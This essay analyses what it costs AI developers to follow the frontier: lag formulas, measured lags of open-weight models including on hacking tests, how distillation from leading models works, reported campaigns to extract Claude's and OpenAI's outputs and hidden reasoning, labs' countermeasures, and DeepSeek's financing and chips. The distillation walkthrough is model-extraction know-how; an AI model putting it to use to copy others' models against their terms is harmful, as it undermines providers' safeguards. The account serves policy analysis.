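If the leaders' run costs $1 billion, a follower four months behind needs $170 million to $460 million for its own, and a follower a year behind needs $5 million to $95 million. The uncertainty about *d* changes the cost less than threefold at four months, but 20-fold at a year. These sums cover only the final run, which uses roughly a tenth to a quarter of research compute.

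The estimates of *d* count FLOP, so they leave out cheaper hardware. A follower that can buy or rent current chips also benefits from the 1.49-fold yearly gain in performance per dollar. This increases a threefold yearly fall in cost to about 4.5-fold, and the bill becomes 40 percent at a four-month lag and 6.4 percent at a one-year lag. Chinese developers that cannot legally buy the best chips get less of this saving.

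At a constant lag, the follower's bill grows as fast as the leaders', currently 3.5 times a year. A run that costs $95 million this year costs $330 million next year and almost $1.2 billion the year after. Faster algorithmic progress lowers the starting bill but doesn't slow its growth, because the follower pays what the leaders spent L years ago divided by d^L, and d^L doesn't change if the lag stays the same. A follower one year behind can therefore estimate next year's bill by dividing the leaders' current spending by d.

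A follower whose budget stays flat falls further behind every year, by

12 × ln(a) ÷ ln(a × d) months.

On a fixed budget, the lag grows by 6.4 months a year if *d* is 3, 4.9 months if it is 6, 3.7 months if it is 16 and 2.8 months if it is 60. Someone who starts four months behind would be a year behind after about 15 months if *d* is 3, and after just under three years if it is 60.

The formula is least reliable at short lags. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, points out that a follower that understood a leader's methods on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with them. A follower four months behind would then have about a month to work out what the leader did. Most followers that close must already have been running their own experiments on the same ideas, and the formula leaves out the cost of those experiments.

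### How far behind followers are

The most systematic measurements of the lag are for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI compared them with closed models on its Capabilities Index, which joins benchmarks by the same method as Ho and colleagues. For every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date when that model would have matched the frontier. The average lag was four months, or eight points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A similar analysis in October 2025 found a lag of three months.

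The researchers used a lenient test for "level with the frontier". They reshuffled the benchmark scores many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the reshuffled samples. Requiring the open model's actual estimate to be higher lengthens the lag to six months. The researchers also note that the true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot train on, and because leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. One weakness of its evidence is that people who run private tests often use open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly.

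On hacking tasks the lags are similar or a little longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the best open-weight model at the time, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 of June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also ran GLM-5.2 on simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. On one attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Through most of 2025 AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

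AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had few networks to test on, and it thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open models. A more important caveat for the future is that a follower only a few months behind may need much longer to match a large jump the frontier has made since. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The two organizations used different tests, so the higher figure does not show that the lag has grown since June.

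Other measurements give similar lags. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research that put open models about 5.7 months behind on 291 hacking tasks. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open and closed, had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. That range matters for budgeting because the lag can change a good deal within a few years. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, the lag moves in cycles. A leading laboratory opens a gap with a new kind of model, such as one that reasons, and the others close it as they work out the method.

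The lag is also hard to judge at any one moment. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Amodei estimated in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Ten weeks later, Axios reported, Moonshot released a model that rivaled the best American ones on important benchmarks. Both can be true, since general benchmarks do not measure the capabilities Amodei was talking about.

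All the open-weight figures describe the best model available from any open developer at the time, and the leading developer changes. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on January 27, 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5 two weeks later with a lower score on Epoch AI's index. A single follower should expect a longer average lag than the group.

### Whether budgets explain the lags

The formula also works in reverse. A follower that spends B when the leaders spend F can expect a lag of

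L = ln(F ÷ B) ÷ ln(a × d) years.

Anthropic was spending about $12 billion a year on research compute in the first half of 2026. A program built around a K3-sized model, with Z.ai's ratio of experiments to final runs, would cost about $440 million. If experiments get cheaper at the same rate as final runs, this difference in spending implies an expected lag of 17 months when *d* is 3, 13 months at 6, 10 months at 16 and 7 months at 60. The measured lags are mostly four to seven months, so followers are closer to the frontier than their budgets would suggest, except under the highest estimate of algorithmic progress.

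Part of the explanation may be that the leaders' research spending covers things that don't show up in their released models, such as employees' own use of AI and work on future models. Benchmarks that overstate followers' abilities would also shrink the measured lag. But followers may also get some of their savings immediately, rather than gradually as the lag grows. In Epoch AI's data, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score three months after Sonnet's release, with about an eighth of the FLOP. Even if the compute needed to reach a given score fell 60-fold each year, it would fall less than threefold in three months.

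The fall in computing needed for a given score looks more ordinary over a longer period. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after GPT-4, used about a sixth of the FLOP and scored seven points higher, which implies that the computing needed fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year. When models are released only months apart, a difference between their developers can look like progress over time. In the case of Claude and DeepSeek-V3, either Anthropic used more computing than it had to, DeepSeek had help from stronger models, or the FLOP estimate for Claude, which Epoch AI rates as "likely" rather than "confident", is too high.

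Ho's essay is more cautious about tenfold gaps in computing. He thinks learning from leading models can narrow such a gap severalfold but probably cannot close it. His argument concerns a follower that wants to compete at the frontier today. For one that accepts a lag, the formula implies that a tenfold smaller budget adds 5 to 12 months to the lag.

### Sunk costs that the leaders choose

The growth rate *a* results from the leaders' decisions, not from a physical law, and economists have a theory of why the leaders might keep making those decisions.

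A *sunk cost* is money that a company cannot recover if it leaves the market. Experiments and training runs are sunk, because a model that rivals have overtaken is worth little. Chips are only partly sunk, since their owner can sell them or rent them out. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton separated costs that technology sets, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory, from costs that companies choose to win customers, such as advertising and research. A growing market has room for more companies if technology sets the cost, but if companies choose it, the leaders spend more as the market grows, and the number of companies can stay small.

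Suppose a market is worth $10 billion a year and a competitive product takes $1 billion of research. If the market grows to $100 billion and the required research stays at $1 billion, many more companies can afford to enter. If the leaders respond by spending $10 billion each on better products, a newcomer has the same chance of success as before but must risk ten times as much money. Amodei's remark that companies spend their efficiency gains on better models fits the second case.

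*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) found fierce competition among the leading companies in the market for large AI models, but also economies of scale and scope that could concentrate the market later. The upfront price of hardware is another obstacle for developers that buy their chips. Cottier and colleagues found that this price grew 2.5-fold a year across 40 models, as fast as the cost of training.

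Sutton's mechanism needs customers who will pay for the better product, and many AI customers may not. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less. The chief executive of the software company Kong, Augusto Marietti, said use of open-weight models had surged in the previous quarter because flagship models were too expensive. If enough customers choose cheaper models, followers can stay in business at a long lag without matching the leaders' spending, but they would not be near the frontier.

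### Whether AI-assisted research will widen the lag

The formula assumes that better methods keep reaching followers at the same speed. That may stop being true if AI systems do more of the research, because the leaders have the best systems and the most chips to run them on. Ho expects this to widen the gap in capability even if the gap in computing stays the same. He described the gains in April 2026 as perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and thought this would probably change within a few years.

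The leaders are using these tools more and more. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. But that figure measures how much the researchers use the tools, not how much faster their research goes.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models a much stronger case, in which a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. It starts by assuming that half of recent progress came from more computing and half from better software. Forethought calls the exercise speculative and acknowledges that guesswork strongly affects the results. In such a case, following would be much harder because the company could keep the system for its own use, and followers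 would have to do without it or build their own.

The main argument against a sudden widening of the lag is that research also needs computing for experiments. Without more chips, AI research can speed itself up if doubling the research effort more than doubles software efficiency. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. The Epoch AI essay argues that correcting for faster software progress raises the estimates, while the dependence of many gains on the size of the training run lowers them. Its author now thinks a self-sustaining acceleration is less likely than before, but still possible. A shortage of computing would slow the leaders' automated researchers, but it would not necessarily help followers, because the leaders would still have far more chips for experiments.

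Followers can also use AI for research. They can rent the leaders' coding agents where the leaders allow it, or run open-weight models that are some months older. The measured lags show no clear trend so far. The lag grew from three months to four on Epoch AI's general index, but shrank from 6–10 months to 4–7 on AISI's hacking tests. Both comparisons end before the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI's use of coding agents was rising fastest.

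In the formula, a private advantage for the leaders would multiply a follower's cost. If automated research gave the leaders a threefold efficiency gain that never reached followers, a follower would have to pay three times as much to match any model built with it. A follower that could not pay more would have to accept an extra lag of 2.5 to 5.6 months, depending on *d*. A follower four months behind today would then be about 6.5 to 10 months behind, which is still near the frontier. A tenfold private gain would put it 9 to 16 months behind.

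## Distillation and other ways of learning from leading models

Following costs less than leading partly because a follower can learn from the leaders' models. The most disputed way to do this is *distillation*, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of copying American models this way, while the Chinese government calls distillation ordinary practice. The outputs probably cost a few million dollars, while a year of near-frontier development costs $300 million to $700 million. It is harder to establish how much of that development spending the outputs replace.

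### How distillation works

The developer first writes prompts that cover the skills it wants its own model to learn, such as repairing software or solving physics problems. It gives them to the stronger model, called the *teacher*, and saves the replies, including the reasoning if it can get it. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the American researcher Nathan Lambert estimates that a typical collection has about a million prompts. He says that good prompts are now often harder to get than good answers, and that answers are very hard to train on without the reasoning behind them.

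The developer then keeps only the answers that are correct and useful. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives examples from a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. Alibaba researchers had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the responses before using them.

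Next the developer trains its own model, the *student*, to predict the teacher's answers one token at a time. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning, and it reduces the quantity

loss = −Σ log p(next token | everything before it),

where p is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. A student that gave that token a 50 percent chance has a loss of 0.69 on it, and one that gave it 90 percent has a loss of 0.11. In the original form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in Lambert's newsletter, points out that outsiders cannot do this with the leading commercial models, because the companies do not reveal the necessary information.

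Finally, the developer continues with reinforcement learning. This training corrects the student's own behavior, so the student has to produce the answers it is rewarded for, and the developer cannot buy them from the teacher. A teacher can still write the tasks or grade the attempts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. Lambert doubts that this had a substantial effect, because there were very few samples, and thinks followers cannot afford to use the strongest models as graders throughout training.

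### Published methods, open models and knowing what is possible

A follower that learns a method from a paper pays only to reproduce it, but the leaders can read the same papers. Anson Ho argues in an essay for Epoch AI that a technique narrows the gap only if it helps developers with little computing power more than it helps those with a lot. If a new method doubles what everyone gets from a chip, a developer with ten times as many chips keeps its advantage.

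Building on an open-weight model saves more money, because another developer has already paid for the pre-training. Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor, an American maker of coding software, said it built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi. Pre-training a model the size of Kimi K3 costs an estimated $54 million. However, a company that starts from an open model begins some months behind the leaders and depends on the original developer to keep funding and publishing new models.

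Developers can also distill from open-weight models, which their creators have released for others to use. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how the American company Thinking Machines pre-trained its Inkling model independently but used data generated by Kimi K2.5 to start its fine-tuning.

Followers can see for free that a result is possible, which can save them money on research that would have failed. If a leader has several untested ideas, each with a one-in-five chance of working and a $10 million testing cost, it will spend $50 million on average for each success. A follower that learns which idea worked can reproduce it for $10 million. A follower that learns only that one of them worked must still search for it, but no longer risks finding that none of them works.

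### The price of the answers

Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. It did not say how long the exchanges were. If each answer had 2,000 tokens and cost $20 per million tokens, the calculation for MiniMax would be:

13 million × 2,000 = 26 billion tokens

26 billion tokens × $20 per million ≈ $520,000

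At 10,000 tokens per exchange, the cost is $2.6 million. Both the lengths and the price are assumptions. Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, and Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips* gives a price of $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6. At that price and 25,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax would have paid about $8 million. Claude Fable's output costs twice as much, according to Fortune (2026), so the same amount of text would cost $16 million. These figures exclude the text a developer sends to the model, which costs extra and can be long in coding work.

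The next table applies the $20 price to the other campaigns Anthropic has described. The Alibaba figure comes from a later report of more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, covered by the American radio station 93.5 The Lloyd.

| Developer accused | Exchanges | At 2,000 tokens each | At 10,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | $136,000 | $680,000 |
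| MiniMax | 13 million | $520,000 | $2.6 million |
| Alibaba | 151 million | $6 million | $30 million |

MiniMax's $2.6 million for the answers would be less than 2 percent of the $141 million it reported spending on research compute in a year. Training on the answers would cost even less, roughly $180,000 for one pass with a model the size of K3. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, one pass over 130 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of one percent of K3's estimated pre-training compute.

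A developer could buy the same amount of text from DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model, for about $450,000 at DeepSeek's price of $3.48 per million tokens. A follower that pays for Claude's answers is therefore paying for quality, and may also be paying for computing it cannot get any other way. Interconnects describes commercial models as a shortcut to more computing for laboratories that have money but cannot get enough chips. Its writer worked on the open model Olmo 3, whose developers made synthetic data using millions of chip-hours on a government supercomputer and cloud credits from a research program.

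### How much distillation adds

Training the same model twice, once with a leader's answers and once without, would directly show how much those answers help. Outsiders have no such comparison for the accused companies' models. The closest evidence comes from projects that publish their data and recipes. Lambert reports that two of them, OpenThoughts and Olmo, have had great difficulty updating their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller model is often the best teacher. Interconnects adds that researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs make the student worse. A follower that buys answers from the best model may therefore gain little until it has run its own experiments to learn how to use them.

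The amounts of data suggest that distillation could have helped some of the accused companies more than others. Interconnects estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of training, while DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model. For comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens. Distillation helps most where a developer has no training program of its own for a skill. Lambert gives the example of CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems on which American laboratories are far ahead. A follower could start with a leader's worked solutions, but it would still need a long time to generate more data, filter it and run reinforcement learning.

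Lambert thinks the benefit of distillation is shrinking, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance and fine-tuning for less. He also argues that Fable 5 probably came out too late to be used in training Kimi K3. If so, Moonshot got close to the leaders without learning from their newest model, though it may have learned from older ones. Lambert builds open models and has an interest in keeping distillation permitted, but his argument about timing does not depend on that.

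Denain and Wu note that MiniMax's high share of spending on final runs is consistent with Anthropic's accusation, since copying would have let MiniMax skip experiments, but they consider the evidence inconclusive. MiniMax's campaign may also have come too late to affect its spending figures, which end in September 2025. Anthropic gave no dates for the campaign, which was still under way when Anthropic detected it.

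Z.ai is also a poor comparison, because it may have distilled too. If both companies distilled, comparing them would understate the effect of distillation. Denain and Wu note that Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often called itself Claude. They give this little weight, since the name could have come from text on the web. But The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reported that in October 2026 Anthropic accused Z.ai of trying to distill Claude while developing GLM-5.3.

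An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side offered measurements. The technical evidence fits the second view better, because distillation contributes most to one stage of training and the follower still has to pay for the others.

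### What the student still needs

Distillation cannot replace a capable base model. The Shanghai researchers used their 10,750 examples to fine-tune Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba had already built. Reuters describes the method as a way to preserve selected skills in smaller systems, not to reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing. A follower that wants to match the leaders in all areas must either train a base model nearly as good as theirs or wait for someone to publish one.

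A distilled model also usually trails its teacher, because the developer cannot start collecting answers until the teacher is available. Collection can begin quickly after that. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. Training takes longer. According to NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models*, which relays a report by *The Information*, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017 benefited from distilling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. DeepSeek launched it on October 17, 2026, 44 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. If the report is right, a developer with a good base model can use a leader's answers to make a better product in about six weeks, though not necessarily one as good as the leader's.

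A student model can surpass its teacher. Interconnects reports that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus within the company. Filtering outputs carefully and repeating the process quickly can produce data better than the teacher's average answer. But by the time a follower overtakes a released model, the leader may have a newer one. Ho's essay argues that training on rivals' outputs mainly helps a developer catch up, and that the developer must innovate faster itself to have a chance of overtaking them.

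### Accusations and replies

The dispute began with R1. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on reasoning that OpenAI's models do not normally show to users. DeepSeek has said that it trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on text collected from the web and did not intentionally use synthetic data generated by OpenAI. The web text may still have contained OpenAI's output, and DeepSeek's statement does not cover the later training that turned V3 into R1.

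Anthropic was more specific in its February 2026 accusations. It said it had linked each campaign to a laboratory "with high confidence", partly by matching technical details of the requests to known staff. It did not publish the underlying records. In a June letter, it told two American senators that it had linked 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September it was accusing seven Chinese laboratories, including Xiaomi's.

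OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes an effort to obtain its models' hidden reasoning that began in early July. OpenAI found related activity by more than 15,000 users and linked a core group to individuals associated with Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Moonshot had earlier denied developing its models through distillation. The October report about Astra relied on unnamed people, and OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it. IBTimes UK notes that no one has independently published server logs, account records or training data that would confirm the campaigns.

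The American government adopted the companies' accusations in April 2026. A White House memo described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities, and the State Department told its embassies to warn other governments. China's foreign ministry called the charges groundless. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation and of using banned Nvidia chips. But hours later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on OpenAI's outputs, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reported.

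China's main reply to American complaints about distillation is that everyone does it. After several American agencies issued a joint advisory in September, the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Global Times, a state newspaper, 2026). Beijing had already accused American companies in July of training on Chinese models' outputs (*Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Chinese officials were a little softer in private. At meetings in Chengdu that month, they told the US Commerce Department that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no commitments.

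Much of the dispute is about whether distillation breached contracts. The technique itself is not illegal, and Kratsios himself has called its legitimate use a "vital part" of creating open models, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic does not sell access in China. But no court has found that the accused companies broke these rules. Some Chinese developers have asked their own regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organized collection.

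### Countermeasures

In February 2026 Anthropic's defenses against distillation were mainly detection, stricter checks on new accounts, and sharing information with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. It was also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. One such limit, which restricted Fable 5's responses to suspected distillation without telling the user, drew complaints in June. Anthropic apologized, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. Fable 5 would now visibly pass these requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to WinBuzzer (2026). Such restrictions also affect legitimate researchers, whose requests can resemble a competitor's.

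Anthropic says its later measures were more effective. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported on October 12 that early evidence showed distillers collecting 90 to 99 percent less data, and put the rate of false alarms below 0.1 percent. No outsider has checked these figures, and some of the drop may come from developers that switched to other providers. Sources cited by IBTimes UK said that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed Chinese laboratories toward OpenAI.

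If followers had spent the same amount but received 10 to 100 times less text, each token would have cost 10 to 100 times as much. MiniMax's collection would then cost $26 million to $260 million instead of $2.6 million. A follower of its size might still pay $26 million, but $260 million would be more than the cost of all MiniMax's research compute. Costs would rise this much only if every leading company defended its models equally well and no open-weight model served as a substitute.

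The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote in July that sanctions and trade blacklisting would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft. Interconnects argues that restricting chip sales would have far more effect, since completely preventing distillation seems almost impossible. Anthropic also favors chip controls and says that distilling at scale requires advanced chips.

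The analyst Ben Thompson has instead proposed, in Willison's (2026) summary, a new American law that would treat collecting data for training as fair use and bar terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. Thompson argues that stopping distillation is nearly impossible and that the leading companies' objections are hypocritical because they trained on unlicensed data themselves. Anthropic's October results, if they hold up, weaken his argument that distillation is nearly impossible to stop, but don't affect the charge of hypocrisy.

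### Models that the public cannot use

Followers cannot distill a model they have no access to, so a leader prevents distillation of its best model for as long as it keeps that model internal. Followers can still learn from papers, former employees and any announcement of what the model can do.

A follower may still gain some of a hidden model's ability by distilling the released one, because, as Interconnects notes, leading laboratories keep internal models to generate training data for the ones they sell. A leader that withholds a model also gives up revenue that would help cover its cost. This matters to Anthropic, whose customers are paying for most of its research in 2026. Interconnects expects the leading laboratories to keep selling direct access to their models, even if some reserve the newest ones for their own products.

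Interconnected, a similarly named blog by a different author, predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback for the Chinese laboratories that rely on distillation, and that a domestic industry would supply the missing data. It expects large technology companies to suffer least because they have their own data, such as Xiaomi's from its devices and ByteDance's from its videos. It expects independent laboratories to suffer most, since they would have to buy more data or spend more on computing to generate it. Some of them, such as Moonshot, which raised $2 billion in May 2026, already depend on investors for their budgets.

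## How DeepSeek paid for its models and why it took outside money

DeepSeek is the best-known developer to have come near the frontier on its own money. From 2023 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he co-founded, and DeepSeek released V3, R1 and a preview of V4 before it had any outside investors. In June 2026 it raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, and by November it had raised twice as much again. Its history shows how far a self-funded follower can get and why one with a rich owner might still turn to investors.

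### The hedge fund behind DeepSeek

Liang and two university classmates began trading during the global financial crisis and later founded Zhejiang High-Flyer Asset Management, which uses mathematical models to pick trades. DeepSeek began in 2023 as an offshoot of the fund's AI research unit, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026).

The new company could use chips the fund already had. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reported in January 2025 that High-Flyer had bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. A start-up without such a parent would have had to raise money for hardware before training anything.

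DeepSeek also had no outside shareholders asking for products. Liang held nearly 90 percent of the company before its first funding round, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. He used this freedom to concentrate on research. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) argues that this focus hurt him later, because he did not turn R1's fame in 2025 into a business that could support the next models.

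### What V3 and R1 cost

DeepSeek's well-known figure of less than $6 million is the cost of one training run, assuming chips rent for $2 per hour. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* breaks it down as follows.

| Stage | Hours on H800 chips | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328M |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238M |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010M |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576M |

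The total leaves out earlier research and experiments, as well as the cost of training an existing R1-series model. Post-training, the final stage, cost only $10,000 partly because V3 learned to reason from that model.

The $2 rental rate also understates the cash the run required. DeepSeek's researchers used 2,048 H800s, which they call "our cluster", and finished pre-training in less than two months. At about $27,000 per chip, including servers and network, buying that cluster would cost $55 million, ten times the published figure.

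DeepSeek's researchers put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000 in a September 2025 paper in *Nature*. Adding the figure for V3 brings the total to $5.9 million.

Outside estimates of DeepSeek's hardware were far higher. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, including weaker versions made for China, and that the servers had cost about $1.6 billion. That is almost 300 times the price of the V3 run, which would have used 4 percent of the chips. The comparison is not quite fair to DeepSeek, since the same chips also ran High-Flyer's trading models and handled customers' requests.

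Dario Amodei used the same reported number of chips in his January 2025 essay, which argued that V3's cost followed the existing trend. He estimated that the chips cost about $1 billion and concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American laboratories. He also wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so V3 was cheaper than a comparable American model, but by less than the headlines claimed.

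If these estimates are roughly right, a successful hedge fund could pay for near-frontier work without lenders or shareholders. But it needed something like a billion dollars of equipment, and few companies can spend that much on a side project.

### V4 on the same money

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24, 2026, sixteen months after V3. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two mixture-of-experts models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates 49 billion of them for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and activates 13 billion. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and V4-Flash on 32 trillion.

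V3's abstract had advertised the chip-hours. V4's abstract and introduction give none, so outsiders have to estimate the cost. For V4-Pro, the usual rule for pre-training gives:

6 × 49 billion active parameters × 33 trillion tokens ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about three times V3's total and 40 percent of the estimate for Kimi K3. On H800s at $2 an hour and 25 percent utilization, it would cost about $22 million. Other plausible rents and utilization rates give $12 million to $55 million. V4-Flash would add about a quarter. If final runs took the same share of DeepSeek's research compute as of OpenAI's (9.6 percent) or MiniMax's (22.6 percent), all the computing behind the two models would have cost between $120 million and $285 million.

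V4's post-training would push the figure up. DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, ran reinforcement learning on each, and then trained a single model to imitate all the experts. That takes far more computing than the 5,000 chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3's post-training.

The sixteen months probably also included an expensive failure. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr, in a report translated by ChinaTalk, said that DeepSeek had a serious training failure in mid-2025 while moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. 36Kr also reported that DeepSeek postponed work on generating images and other media, mainly because it was short of computing power and cash. This is the most direct evidence that relying on Liang's money limited what the company could do before the funding round, though it comes from unnamed insiders.

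Even so, V4 came close to the frontier. DeepSeek's own researchers estimated from reasoning benchmarks that it trailed the best models by about 3 to 6 months. On those benchmarks, V4-Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In DeepSeek's internal tests of longer tasks that a model carries out by itself, V4-Pro did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approached Claude Opus 4.5.

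Outside assessments were less favorable than DeepSeek's own. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote that V4 was not competitive with the American frontier. It considered DeepSeek's estimate broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months and thought the gap might be widening. ChinaTalk wrote that V4 felt further behind than DeepSeek claimed.

By any of these figures, V4 is still within a year of the leaders. DeepSeek found that V4-Pro performed about as well as Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on public benchmarks of tasks that a model carries out by itself. The makers of those models, Moonshot and Z.ai, had both raised money from investors. DeepSeek had kept up with them while funding itself, but it had lost the clear lead over Chinese rivals that it held in early 2025.

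### The chips that money could not buy

Liang blamed American export controls for holding DeepSeek back. A larger budget does not remove this limit, because Nvidia may not sell its best chips to Chinese customers at any price. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with the controls, and Washington banned its export to China as well in October 2023.

Accounts differ on which chips trained V4. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors. AI Proem's *What DeepSeek V4 means for Huawei and Nvidia* reports that Huawei claimed a part in training V4-Flash, but that DeepSeek did not disclose whose chips it had used for V4. ChinaTalk thinks the model probably still relied on Nvidia. Cunningham notes that training has several stages and that Huawei did not specify which ones used its chips. He finds it plausible that DeepSeek used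 Huawei's chips for much of the post-training, but sees no proof that it used them for pre-training, which is harder for them.

It is harder because the chips in a training cluster must exchange updates constantly, while copies of a finished model can answer customers independently. Cunningham estimates how many of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips it takes to match one of Nvidia's GB300s:

- about two for memory
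- about three for answering customers
- about five for raw computing speed
- eight to ten for training a frontier model

By his figures, a K3-sized run would take about 58 million hours on the Huawei chips and 6 million on Nvidia's. A Chinese developer with enough money can still pay for such a run on Huawei chips, but would need many more machines, more power and more engineers to keep the cluster working.

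Meituan's LongCat 2.0 suggests that Chinese companies can train large models on Chinese chips. Meituan says it used more than 50,000 of them. Training took about 10^25 FLOP, almost the same as V4-Pro, and Cunningham estimates that the final run lasted about 33 days. He finds Meituan's account technically plausible but notes that nobody can verify it independently and that LongCat performs well below the frontier. He concludes that export controls raise costs and slow Chinese developers, but increasingly affect how they design their models more than whether they can build them.

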